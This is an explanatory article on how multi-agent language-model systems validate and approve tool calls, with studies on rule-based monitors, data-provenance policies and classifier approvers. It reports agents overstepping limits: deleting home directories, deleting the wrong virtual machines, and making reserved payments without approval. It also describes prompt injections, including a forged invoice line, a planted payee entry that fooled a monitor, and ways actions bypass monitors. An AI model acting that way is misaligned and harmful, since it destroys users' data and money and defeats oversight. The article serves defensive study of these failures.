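# How multi-agent language-model systems limit and check what agents do with one another's outputs

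## What needs checking when one agent acts on another's output?

A multi-agent system is a set of AI agents that divide a task among themselves and pass text to one another. Some of that text leads to real actions. For example, one agent reports that an invoice is in order, and another agent, which has never seen the invoice, pays it. Developers therefore put checks between the message and the payment. These can be fixed rules about amounts and recipients, or a second language model that reads the request and approves or refuses it. Many of the ideas come from computer security, where engineers have worked for decades on how one program can safely act on behalf of someone else.

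### Agents, tool calls and handoffs

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes AI models that work on computer systems for a user "by repeatedly calling tools in a loop". An *agent* here is a language model running in such a loop. A *tool call* is a structured request, written by the model, that names a function and gives the values to run it with, such as a mail function with an address and a message. Ordinary software, not the model, runs the function and returns the result to the model, which then chooses its next step. An agent asked to summarise what recent emails mention about an event and save the summary to a file will make a search call, some retrieval calls and a call that writes to disk.

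For longer tasks, developers often use several agents. A *coordinating agent* divides the user's request among *subagents*, each of which works on its part with its own tools. This design is now used commercially as well as in research. The "ultra" mode of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, delegates work to submodels, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

A *handoff* occurs when one agent passes a task, result or approval to another. The sending agent usually rewords what it passes on, and the receiving agent may never see what the user wrote. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MASDRIFT*, a benchmark of 600 office tasks, that a goal and the limits on it are separate pieces of information, so an agent can receive the goal without the limits. In their tests, limits were lost even without an attacker, and in about a fifth of tasks in the deepest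 hierarchies, agents took actions that the user had reserved.

### An example: preparing vendor payments

One of the MASDRIFT tasks concerns payments to vendors, and a constructed version of it will serve throughout. A user in a finance department asks a multi-agent system to validate the pending vendor payments and prepare the batch, and adds that nothing should go out before the user has approved it. A coordinating agent divides the work among three subagents:

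- The invoice agent reads the invoices and compares them with purchase orders and delivery records.
- The drafting agent turns the results into a batch, which is a list of vendors, bank accounts and amounts.
- The payment agent holds the payment tool, the function that actually sends money.

Although the user only wants the batch prepared, the payment tool is connected because somebody will have to issue the batch once the user approves it. Real systems often have both kinds of tool within reach, and Xu and colleagues deliberately built all their tasks this way. For instance, an agent that has to draft a referral letter can also see the tool that faxes it. The agent may then overstep because of the ordinary tendency to finish a job.

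Suppose the invoice agent writes that all fourteen invoices are valid and ready for payment. The drafting agent builds the batch and passes it on with the note "validated and approved, please process". The payment agent then receives a well-formed request from the expected sender. Over two handoffs, "ready" has become "approved", although the user has not approved anything.

### Where a check can sit

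There are four places in this process where a check could go.

When the drafting agent receives the invoice results, software can confirm that they came from the invoice agent and that every line has an invoice number, an account and an amount. A reviewing model can also check the text for anything odd, such as an instruction in a field that should hold an address.

When the coordinating agent delegates parts of the task, the system can limit the access that goes with each part. The drafting agent needs to read purchase orders but doesn't need the payment tool. The system can enforce these limits through credentials that state what their holder may do.

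Before the surrounding software runs the payment agent's tool call to send money, a *validator* can compare the call with the stated rules (the *policy*) and allow it, refuse it or pass it to a person.

After the function runs, a check on the returned result can compare the bank's response with the batch and stop a false "payment complete" message from reaching the next agent.

The check before the tool call matters most for preventing harm, because until then the agents have only produced text. An agent can still ignore a wrong message, and an overly broad permission may never be used. Once a payment call runs, the money is gone, and a check on the result can only raise an alarm or start an attempt to recover it. Xu and colleagues classified 99.0% of the reserved actions in their benchmark as irreversible.

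The other checks are still needed. A validator just before the payment may receive only a list of account numbers, while a check on the original invoice could have shown that the account was new. But an earlier check can't replace the final one, because any later agent may alter the content after it has passed.

"Before the tool call" is a clear place for a check only when the tool has a clear meaning, as a function that issues a payment does. An agent that operates a web browser produces clicks and keystrokes, and Christodorescu and colleagues argue that rules written at that level break easily. They cite ceLLMate, which confines browser agents by checking the requests the browser sends to websites, where a click on "pay" appears as a payment request. Zhou and Zhang (2026) add in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that one call can set off effects in several other services, and that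 a delayed operation can outlive its approval. If the payment agent schedules a transfer for Friday and the user withdraws approval on Thursday, a check that ran on Wednesday is out of date.

### Four questions about a message

When a validator receives the payment agent's request, "verifying" it can mean answering any of at least four different questions.

| Question | In the payment example | Kind of check |
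|---|---|---|
| Who sent this? | Did this batch come from the drafting agent, unaltered? | Structural |
| May this agent do this? | Does the payment agent have permission to pay these vendors these amounts? | Structural |
| Is the claim true? | Did the goods arrive, and does the account belong to the vendor? | Semantic |
| Did the user want it? | Did the user mean this batch to go out now? | Semantic |

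A *structural check* concerns form, identity, permission, order or limits, and doesn't require judging what a message means. A program can do it by comparing a signature, looking up a name on a list or adding up amounts. A *semantic check* is a judgment of whether a message is true or whether an action fits what the user meant. It usually requires a person or a model, and often evidence from outside the conversation.

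Answering one of these questions tells you little about the others. The drafting agent can send an authentic message with a false claim in it. The payment agent can have correct figures and every permission it needs, yet still issue a payment the user wanted to hold back.

Zhou and Zhang distinguish permissions, grants, and approvals. A *permission* is a specific operation that the policy allows. A *grant* is the part of their authority that a user delegates for a task, under stated conditions. An *approval* is an explicit confirmation of a sensitive step by the user or a designated reviewer. In the payment example, the payment agent has permission to use its tool, but the grant covers only preparation and there is no approval. A system that checks only permissions will let the payment through.

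Zhou and Zhang also observe that information can inform a decision without giving anyone authority to act. An agent can use a trusted directory to confirm the address of a report's intended recipient, but the directory entry doesn't authorize anyone to send the report. Similarly, the invoice agent's finding that an invoice is valid is evidence about the invoice, not about whether the user has agreed to pay it. Xu and colleagues state as a principle that neither the readiness of a task, nor agreement among agents, nor the completion of earlier steps counts as authorization from the user.

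Some semantic checks can be made partly structural, though. Applying the instruction "Nothing goes out before I approve it" takes some understanding. But if the system stores approvals as records that only the user can create, a simple program can refuse any payment that lacks a matching record. That makes part of the check on the user's wishes structural, although no record can establish whether the user read the batch before approving it. Part of checking for truth can become structural too. A rule can require each account number to match the company's vendor file, but this works only if the vendor file is right.

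### Four ideas from computer security

A *reference monitor* is a validator outside the program it supervises. Every protected action must pass through it, a requirement security engineers call *complete mediation*. Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that a language model can fill this role by itself, because a monitor that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests still allows 1%, which an attacker can look for, and because nobody can prove that a model will always enforce its policy.

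*Least privilege* means giving each component only the permissions its task requires. An agent asked to comment on one issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that this is difficult because the right permissions for an agent depend on the request, whereas the developer of a phone app can choose them in advance.

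*Prompt injection* is text that steers an agent towards someone else's instructions when the agent reads it. For example, a dishonest vendor could add a line to an invoice saying that its bank details have changed and that the payment has already been approved. Agents can't ignore all instructions in what they read, because they learn how to use a tool from its documentation. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish harmful injections from useful instructions by where the text came from and how far it changes the task.

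A *confused deputy* is a program or agent that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority for their own purpose. The term comes from Norman Hardy, who in 1988 described a compiler (a program that translates code) with legitimate access to a billing file. *Data as Code* (Vaughan, 2026) recounts that a user told the compiler to write its output to the billing file's path, and the compiler overwrote the file. The payment agent is in the same position if the vendor's false line reaches it through the invoice agent and the drafting agent, because the sender is genuine and the payment agent has real permission to act.

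### The file deletions of July 2026

A well-known failure of this kind involved no attacker. On July 10, 2026, the day after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, the technology investor Matt Shumer was using it in Ultra mode in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Xu and colleagues summarize the task as cleaning up one project directory. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a subagent with a reviewing role got the value of `$HOME` (the variable that holds the location of a user's personal files) wrong and ran a command to delete Shumer's home directory and everything in it. By the time Shumer stopped the process, most of the files were gone.

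OpenAI looked into what it called a handful of such reports. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex, explained that the deletions mostly happened when users had enabled full access mode and ran Codex without automatic review or sandboxing, which confines a program to certain files and functions (reproduced in Willison, 2026). The model tried to redefine `$HOME` to make a temporary directory, then deleted the real home directory in what Sottiaux called "an honest mistake".

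Codex has a check for this situation. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that it asks the user before editing files outside the workspace, the folder it is working in. Full access mode let the command run without that check, and Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, reported that Shumer acknowledged using the mode. So the subagent was a genuine part of the system and had technical permission to delete the files. The error was semantic, because the model mistook the directory for a disposable one and the user had not wanted the files deleted.

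Even so, a structural check would probably have been enough. A program can hold back any deletion outside the project directory just by comparing paths. It doesn't need to understand what the user meant, because someone has already translated the user's likely wishes into that boundary.

Two other cases in Ticong's article fit this pattern. The developer Joey Kudish said that Sol finished its assigned task and then began a cleanup that nobody had requested. During the cleanup, he said, a subagent received a wrong or incomplete path in the handoff and started deleting files from the home directory. The other case comes from OpenAI's tests before the release. A user had approved the removal of three named virtual machines (simulated computers). The agent couldn't find them, so it picked three different ones and deleted their workspaces by force. A validator that compared the names in the approval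 with the names in the command would have caught the mismatch. OpenAI said that serious failures of this sort remained uncommon.

Vaughan analyses a Windows incident that is harder to guard against. A user asked Codex to audit the records of earlier sessions. Codex wrote a command that put the path of a record file where the command shell expects a program, so the shell ran the file as if it were a script. The file began with the model's safety instructions, which included a command for deleting the home directory as an example of what never to do. The punctuation around that example happened to be the shell's notation for running a command, so the shell ran the deletion. A validator that read only the command Codex wrote would have found a file path and no deletion. To stop this, the check has to happen when a program tries to remove files.

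OpenAI has since changed Codex to verify the target of a deletion before carrying it out, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which relays a report by the news site The Decoder. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* covers a similar loss with Anthropic's model. Verifying a target requires a rule about which targets are acceptable, and someone has to write that rule before the agent starts work.

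## How does a rule-based validator decide whether a tool call may run?

A rule-based validator is an ordinary program with no language model, so it always gives the same answer for the same call if the rules and records are the same, however persuasive the agent's message was. But it can only compare information that someone has put into a form it can read, and it only checks the calls that developers have routed through it.

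### From a proposed call to a decision

In most frameworks for building agents there is a moment when the software has received the model's tool call but hasn't run it yet. Developers can attach a function at that point, a *hook*, and the framework waits for its answer. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, describes an open design of this kind, the Open Agent Passport. Each agent holds a "passport", a signed credential that lists what the agent may do and up to what limits, such as charging at most $5,000 per payment. A decision takes five steps:

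1. The hook intercepts the call and reads the tool's name and its arguments, such as the amount, currency and recipient of a payment.
2. The validator confirms that the passport is genuine and active, and that it lists this kind of action.
3. The validator finds the policy for this kind of action and tests each rule against the arguments. One such rule refuses any payment above the passport's limit.
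4. If a rule is broken, the validator refuses the call and gives a reason. If the passport requires a person's approval, it escalates. Otherwise it allows the call.
5. The validator signs a record of the call, the decision and the time, and adds it to a log.

Uchibeke measured a median of 53 milliseconds per decision over 1,000 requests, excluding network time, which is short compared with most tool calls. Escalation exists only in the specification so far, so developers using the published software have to build the pause for a human themselves.

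If a validator crashes or becomes unreachable, the Open Agent Passport refuses the call. The checks tested in *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) instead let the call through when they malfunction, so that a bug in a check can't stop legitimate work. For payments, refusing is the better default, because a late payment is much easier to correct than a wrong one.

When the validator refuses a call, the agent receives the reason in place of the tool's result and can try another way to complete the task. Whether it finds a permitted one depends on the model.

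### A rule for the vendor payments

In the vendor-payment example, a short policy for the payment agent's tool could look like this:

```
send_payment(vendor, account, amount, batch)

REFUSE     if account differs from the vendor's account in the vendor file
ESCALATE   if the user has not approved this batch in its present form
ALLOW      otherwise
```

The second line relies on stored records of the user's approvals. Each record holds the batch number and a fingerprint of the contents, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters them.

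Suppose the payment agent proposes to pay €1,840 to a paper supplier, to the account ending in 4471, as part of batch 52. The validator looks up the supplier and finds the same account on record. It then finds an approval record for batch 52 with a matching fingerprint, so the payment goes out.

If a forged line on the invoice gives new bank details and the agent proposes the same payment to an account ending in 9026, the validator refuses the call at the first line of the policy. The note "validated and approved, please process" makes no difference because the policy doesn't use it. If the account is right but the user hasn't approved the batch, the validator holds the call and shows the batch to the user.

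In each case the validator has only compared account numbers and fingerprints. It has made no judgment about whether the supplier delivered any paper.

### Rules on a single call

The simplest rules depend only on the current call. In AgentSpec, a rule language by Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun, each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For the vendor payments, the trigger could be a call to the payment tool, the condition an amount over €10,000, and the response a question to the user. Progent, by Tianneng Shi and colleagues, uses policies that specify which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. A policy for the invoice agent could allow it only to read files in the invoice folder.

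AgentSpec and Progent have both done well in their own tests, which Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*. AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by agents that write code. Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 41% to 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks with prompt injections planted in the material the agent reads.

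The Open Agent Passport has been tested more publicly. Uchibeke's company runs an online game in which people try to talk an AI banking agent into making transfers it shouldn't make. Under a permissive policy, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. At the hardest level, which had a $5,000 prize, none of 879 attempts succeeded. However, the policy at that level gave the agent "zero capabilities" and a limit of $0, so any successful transfer would have meant that the validator was broken. The result is good evidence that talking to the model doesn't get an attacker around the hook, but it doesn't show how well the validator handles the harder case of an agent that has to pay some people and not others.

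Rules that check each call separately also miss harm that builds up over several calls. Under a limit of $5,000 per payment, an agent can still send fourteen payments of $4,900. Uchibeke acknowledges this gap and has drafted rules that keep a running total.

### Rules on order and history

Many office rules require steps to happen in a certain order, such as checking the delivery before paying or getting approval before sending. Engineers write these rules in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about sequences of events, with operators like "always", "eventually" and "until".

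Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, use it to enforce company manuals. One of their examples is a travel policy under which employees must check the distance of a trip before booking it. For a trip from $x$ to $y$, the rule is

$$\neg\,\text{book}(x,y)\ \ \mathbf{W}\ \ \text{checked\_distance}(x,y)$$

The symbol $\neg$ means "not", and $\mathbf{W}$ means "weak until", so the rule forbids a booking until the distance check happens, even if it never does. The validator follows the run and refuses every booking for that trip until the check has happened. The variables tie each check to one trip, so that checking the route from Toronto to Chicago doesn't allow a booking from Toronto to Montreal. For the vendor payments, the same pattern gives $\neg\,\text{pay}(b)\ \mathbf{W}\ \text{approve}(b)$, and approving batch 51 doesn't allow payment of batch 52.

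A rule can also depend on what an earlier call returned. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) includes such a rule for an airline whose agents may cancel a reservation only if the passenger hasn't flown any part of it. The rule allows a cancellation only if an earlier check on the same reservation showed that no flights had been flown, so an agent can't run the check and then cancel regardless of the result.

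Rules about what must happen later are harder to check. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) gives the example that an agent must eventually cite every search it makes. The agent hasn't broken this rule while it can still add the citation, so AgentLTL checks such rules after the run. MENTOR treats finishing as a tool call and refuses it while a duty is outstanding, up to a preset number of calls. Soteria has the agent write a plan first, then uses a proof checker to look for any path through the plan that breaks a rule. In one example, the plan skipped the check for flown flights, and Soteria rejected it before the agent called any tools.

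Each call needs a check even when the plan is correct, because the agent may not follow the plan. On 50 airline tasks, He and colleagues counted 12 violations with GPT-5.4-mini and 22 with Gemini 3 Flash when the agents had verified plans but no validator. With the validator, they counted none for either model.

The agent also has to recover after a refusal. Anand and colleagues saw agents under other systems repeatedly propose the same blocked call. When MENTOR refuses a call, it identifies the broken rule and suggests a permitted next step. On airline tasks, the chance of succeeding in all five attempts at a task rose from 34% to 61% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 55% to 64% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

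Elkoussy and Perez compared a mild and a strict response to violations. In the mild version, the validator blocked the call with a warning but let it through if the agent repeated it unchanged. This improved compliance in five of seven models. In the strict version, the validator ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule. This was the worst of the tested settings for four of the seven models, since the agent had no chance to recover. A validator for a payment tool can't let a forbidden call through on the second try, so it should keep refusing and tell the agent what would be acceptable.

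### Rules on where data came from

In a multi-agent system, one agent often reads the dangerous material and another acts on it. Suppose a vendor's invoice contains a hidden instruction to email all suppliers' bank details to an outside address. The invoice agent copies the instruction into its summary. The drafting agent reads the summary, opens the vendor file and proposes the email. A record of the drafting agent's own tool calls doesn't include the invoice, because that agent never opened it.

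Palumbo and colleagues built PCAS, the Policy Compiler for Agentic Systems, to follow information across such handoffs. It records every message, tool call and tool result in a graph, with an arrow from each event to the events that depend on it. Here the graph has three arrows:

```
invoice      ->  summary
summary      ->  email request
vendor file  ->  email request
```

The policy is written in a form of Datalog, a language in which a program derives new facts from known ones. Two rules are enough to trace indirect influence:

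```
Depends(y, x)  if  there is an arrow from x to y
Depends(y, x)  if  Depends(y, m) and there is an arrow from x to m
```

By the first rule, the email request depends on the summary. An arrow leads from the invoice to the summary, so by the second rule the request also depends on the invoice. The same two rules work through any number of agents. A further rule then uses the result:

```
Deny the email  if  the recipient is outside the company
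                and the request depends on an untrusted document
                and the request depends on sensitive data
```

All three conditions hold, so the monitor blocks the email. An email to a colleague would pass. In general, PCAS lets an action run only if an authenticated agent proposed it, at least one rule allows it and no rule denies it. Datalog suits this job because its evaluation always finishes in reasonable time, and a check that never finished could bring the system down.

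Palumbo and colleagues tested this kind of rule on an agent running GPT-4.1-mini. A file contained a fake "system update" with instructions to send secret merger plans to an outside auditor. With the company's policy only in its prompt, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. With the monitor, it sent them in none of fifteen trials across three configurations. It also completed a harmless task every time, but the task was to email a colleague, which the rule above doesn't restrict, so the test was unlikely to produce a false alarm from that rule.

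Another test of PCAS used a multi-agent system that researches drug side effects. The policy allows an agent to query a US Food and Drug Administration database only after registering the use. The agents made 42 unauthorized queries when the policy was in the prompt, but none went through when the monitor was used. The system also answered all 15 questions correctly with the monitor, compared with 14 without it.

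False alarms are a concern with this method because PCAS's graph links each message a model writes to everything in the model's input, whether or not the model used it. After an agent reads one invoice, the rest of its work carries the "untrusted" mark. A rule against payments based on untrusted documents would therefore block every vendor payment, since every payment starts with an invoice. To avoid this, the policy's author has to name steps that clear the mark, such as a match with the vendor file or the user's approval. The policy language allows this, but the protection then depends on how well those steps work.

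### What blocking does to task success

One might expect a validator to cost some success, since it stops agents from doing things. In several tests success went up.

The best-known figure comes from PCAS, which Palumbo and colleagues tested on tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop under a long written policy. They report that "compliance" across Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rose from 48% with the policy in the prompt to 93% with the monitor. These percentages are rates of task success, from 43 and 84 successful runs out of 90. In the six remaining failures, the agents broke no rule but made mistakes such as leaving a passenger off a booking.

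The choice of tasks probably increased the gain, because the researchers picked six that were each designed to lead the agent into a particular violation. In one, the customer wants to cancel a flight for a reason the airline doesn't accept, then offers a different reason. Palumbo and colleagues later revised the paper and renamed the system FORGE. In the revision, they conclude more modestly, from four case studies and two real-world deployments, that the system blocked violations while preserving task success.

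The measured benefit of checks can depend on which tasks are selected. In an experiment by Reddy and colleagues, checks raised the success rate by 12.4 percentage points across all 50 airline tasks, and by 30 points on eight tasks chosen because they had many violations.

Their study also explains that blocking can help because the airline's tools accept any well-formed request, including requests that the policy forbids. If the agent cancels a ticket that it shouldn't, the tool reports success and the database is now wrong. With GPT-4o mini, 78% of the failures they observed were silent in this way. A refusal makes the mistake visible while there is still time to do something else.

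They wrote four small checks that read the database before a change, and ran every task five times. Success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the share of tasks solved in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%. A repetition with fifteen new runs per task gave almost the same gain in success, from 30.8% to 43.1%. In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation. Agents with the checks solved it in all 16 runs, because the check uses the booking record instead of the customer's story. Agents without the checks solved it in at most 1 of 16.

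A newer model, GPT-5.2, still attempted forbidden changes. With the checks, its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers haven't repeated that experiment, and the uncertainty range for the gain almost includes zero. They also wrote and tested the checks on the same set of tasks, and some of the gain may come from the explanations given with refusals rather than the blocking.

Under Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of airline tasks without a violation, against 56% under the best competing method. But a validator can also reduce how many tasks an agent completes. On Toolathlon, a set of long computer tasks, the same model completed 30.2% of tasks with no validator and 18.6% under Soteria. Most of the completions without a validator broke a rule, and only 11.6% of tasks were completed without a violation, so whether Soteria did better depends on how much those rules matter.

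### How often rules fire on harmless work

A validator's *false-negative rate* is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless actions it blocks. A validator that blocks every action has a false-negative rate of zero but is useless, because it also blocks every harmless action.

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, estimated how often rules that aren't tailored to any one company catch attacks and how often they flag harmless runs. They wrote five rules, each requiring earlier approval for one kind of risky action: deleting, switching off protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing settings. They then checked recorded tool calls with an existing monitoring program, without running any agents. On GPT-4o's recorded runs in AgentDojo, the rules flagged 1,354 of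 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). On STAC, a collection of attacks made up of steps that look harmless on their own, the rules caught the harmful last step in 71.8% of 483 cases.

The 29.3% counts whole runs rather than actions, so it is not quite a false-positive rate. The rules were applied to recordings of finished runs, so nobody knows how many tasks a refusal would have spoiled. The figure also depends heavily on the recordings used. In AgentDojo, the user writes one message and the agent then works alone, so none of the 6,899 recorded runs contains an approval. A rule that requires approval before a transfer will therefore fire on every transfer, and on the banking tasks the five rules fired in 79.2% of harmless runs. In τ-bench, the forerunner of τ²-bench, the user gave explicit permission before a change in 52.5% of the recorded runs, so there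 would have been approvals for the same rules to check.

Rules that use more of the history did better. One, written for the banking tasks, fires only if money is going to someone who doesn't appear in the account's earlier records. It fired in 6 of 25 harmless runs, compared with 11 for the general rule on moving money, and caught 70.0% of successful attacks, compared with 79.2%. This rule would suit the vendor payments, but it will fire on the first payment to every new supplier, so it makes more sense to ask the user when it fires than to refuse the payment.

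Such a rule also gives attackers a new target. Kekatos and colleagues planted one line in the material the agent reads, formatted like an entry in a list of payees. The monitor then mistook the attacker's account for a known one in 94% of the 403 runs it had previously flagged. The researchers changed the rule to count an account as known only if it appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had actually made. After that change, the planted line no longer worked, and the rule caught as many attacks as before. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still defeat the new rule.

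### Who writes the rules, and what goes wrong

Company policies are written for people, so someone has to turn them into code. In most of these projects, a language model writes the first draft. Palumbo and colleagues wrote their Datalog rules with the help of Claude Code and reviewed them by hand. For Soteria, a model drafted the rules, and then He and colleagues compared them with the policy clause by clause. The process took a few hours for each benchmark and produced between 24 and 41 rules.

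MENTOR automates more of the work. One model translates the manual into rules, another generates example runs and labels them as compliant or not, and a program compares those labels with the rules' verdicts. The models revise their output until the labels and verdicts match or they run out of attempts, and a third model resolves disagreements. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that a match doesn't prove that the rules are faithful to the manual. If both models misread a sentence in the same way, the program won't detect the error.

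Some errors in the published studies are instructive:

- Reddy and colleagues compared each refusal with the correct solution of the task. Their rule on cancellations was right in all 161 cases. Their rule on baggage was right in 2 of 42, so it blocked mostly legitimate changes.
- In the same study, a faulty rule for the shop tasks rejected corrected requests that the shop's own software would have accepted.
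- Kekatos and colleagues recognised approvals by searching the names of tools for fragments such as "ack", short for "acknowledge". The search also matched tools for the messaging service Slack.

In all three cases the researchers noticed because they had correct answers or recordings to compare with. A company usually has neither. Staff will complain if a rule blocks legitimate payments, but not if a rule is missing. Soteria's score of 100% conformance on 207 tasks would not reveal a missing rule either, because it measures only whether agents obeyed the rules that Soteria enforces. He and colleagues corrected some of those rules and added others while auditing the results. The score shows that the enforcement works, but whether the rules capture the whole policy depends on the researchers' reading of the documents.

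Some policies are hard to write as rules because they depend on what somebody meant. The airline in τ²-bench, for example, accepts some reasons for cancelling and not others. PCAS has a simple rule that refuses the cancellation if the reason is "accidental booking". But customers don't pick their reason from a list, so a helper function has to extract it from the conversation, and the decision is only as reliable as that extraction. MENTOR explicitly uses a language model for this step, turning the user's request and free-text results into labels to which it then applies fixed rules. The validator's input therefore depends on a judgment of meaning, which can go wrong in the same ways as a reviewing model's judgment.

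### Actions that never reach the validator

Every guarantee in this field depends on complete mediation, the assumption that all protected actions pass through the monitor. A hook on tool calls checks only those calls. If an agent may run its own code, that code can contact a bank's website directly, and the hook receives only the request to run a program. Uchibeke quotes NVIDIA security guidance that once control passes to another process, the application can no longer monitor what happens. The Windows deletion of July 2026 was a failure of this kind, because the command that Codex wrote contained only a file path.

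FORGE closes part of the gap by also intercepting web requests made through two widely used Python libraries. Each additional library or agent framework needs its own connection, which someone must remember to add. Gaps can also arise when an agent starts several tasks at once, because the monitor may have to decide on an action before it has recorded everything the action depends on. A rule about the origin of data can then miss a relevant link.

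Agents can also affect events without calling a protected tool. MENTOR doesn't check what an agent writes to people, so an agent that can't pay an invoice can still tell the user that it has paid. Information can also travel through shared storage. OpenClaw, a personal assistant that several people can use through separate chats, uses the same memory for all the chats. A monitor that watches only messages will miss a fact saved from one person's chat and retrieved in another's.

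Putting the rule inside the tool is more robust. The shop software in τ²-bench, for example, refuses to cancel an order that isn't pending, no matter who makes the request. When Reddy and colleagues added their own checks in front of it, success didn't improve (37 of 64 runs, compared with 40 without them), and they advise leaving out such duplicates. For the vendor payments, the payment service itself would require a matching approval record, so an agent that got around the hook would still be refused without one. This only works if the company controls the service or can persuade its bank to apply the rule. The service also receives only the payment request, so it can't detect that the account number came from a forged line on an invoice three handoffs earlier.

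## How well does a second model work as the approver?

Fixed rules can block only the actions that somebody foresaw. Users mostly authorize actions in ordinary language, such as "clean up my old branches" (a branch is a separate line of work in a code repository), and a list of permitted commands can't settle whether that includes branches on a shared server. Developers therefore give some of these decisions to a second language model, which can handle cases that nobody listed, but its answers to the same case can vary. Yang, Zhou and colleagues gave one such model the same 24 unauthorized actions in three rounds, and it approved 13, 10 and 16 of them (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026).

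### Approval fatigue

The obvious alternative to a second model is to ask the user, which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to do by default before most edits and commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of these permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. Most commands are harmless, so a high acceptance rate isn't necessarily a bad sign. But users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely than permission prompts, although people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

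Many users also avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that approve some commands in advance, and these rules were often broad enough to permit almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of internal users at OpenAI let the Codex agent run any command beginning with "python". For these users, a reviewing model replaces a check they had already mostly given up.

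### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's version is called *auto mode*. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gives the order in which Claude Code handles a proposed action:

1. The user's own rules come first. They can allow a command, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends any "allow" rule broad enough to run arbitrary code, because the riskiest commands would otherwise skip the review.
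2. Claude Code allows actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder. It makes an exception for some protected files, such as its own settings. Anthropic's reason for leaving edits alone is that users can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, by default the model Claude Sonnet 5. This includes most shell commands, web requests and the start of a subagent.

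The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the model rereads the same material, reasons step by step, and makes the final decision.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes tool results so that text planted in a web page can't reach the classifier directly. A separate filter scans tool results for prompt injections before the agent reads them.

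This protection also limits what the classifier can check. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the number or made it up. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse at catching unauthorized actions when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest unauthorized actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

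The classifier's rules are written in plain English. Anthropic explains in its configuration guide that some of them, such as the ban on sending private data out, apply whatever the user says, while an explicit request can override others. For example, "force-push this branch" authorizes a force-push, which overwrites a repository's shared history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't.

Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier should block deployments until the user lifts the restriction. This is close to what the finance user in the vendor-payment example wants. However, the classifier finds these limits by rereading the conversation at every check, so a limit is lost if Claude Code removes the user's message when shortening a long conversation to save space. Anthropic therefore recommends a fixed rule for any limit that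 must be guaranteed.

### Checks when work passes to a subagent

A subagent has its own conversation, in which the coordinating agent's instruction appears where the user's message would normally be. Suppose the finance user said that nothing should go out before approval, but the coordinating agent tells the payment agent to "process batch 52". The user's restriction isn't in the payment agent's conversation, so a classifier that reads only that conversation will treat the payment as the user's request.

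Auto mode checks the task description before the subagent starts, when the classifier can still compare it with what the user wrote. While the subagent works, each of its actions goes through the usual steps. When it finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did, because a subagent with a harmless task may have come across a prompt injection. If the review finds a problem, the coordinating agent still gets the results, but with a warning at the top.

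The warning comes too late to stop a payment, so the check at delegation matters more. Anthropic described this check in March, but according to its documentation, only versions 2.1.178 and later evaluate the task before the subagent starts. Since version 2.1.222, the classifier has also reviewed messages between running agents. Anthropic's published results don't measure any of these handoff checks separately.

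### What happens after a refusal

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code tells the agent to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is available, the current version leaves the blocked action undone and lets the agent continue, whereas the March version ended the run. Claude Code also blocks an action if the classifier fails to return a verdict.

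MENTOR explains its refusals to the agent, but Claude Code has reduced what it tells the agent. Since version 2.1.208, the agent in most sessions receives only the words "Blocked by classifier". The user can look up the blocked action and approve a retry.

### The March 2026 results

Anthropic first tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls in a set of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents. It let through 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to help had gone beyond what the user authorized, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

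The reasoning stage made the classifier block fewer harmless calls but let through more overeager actions. The fast stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless calls and let through only 6.6% of overeager actions.

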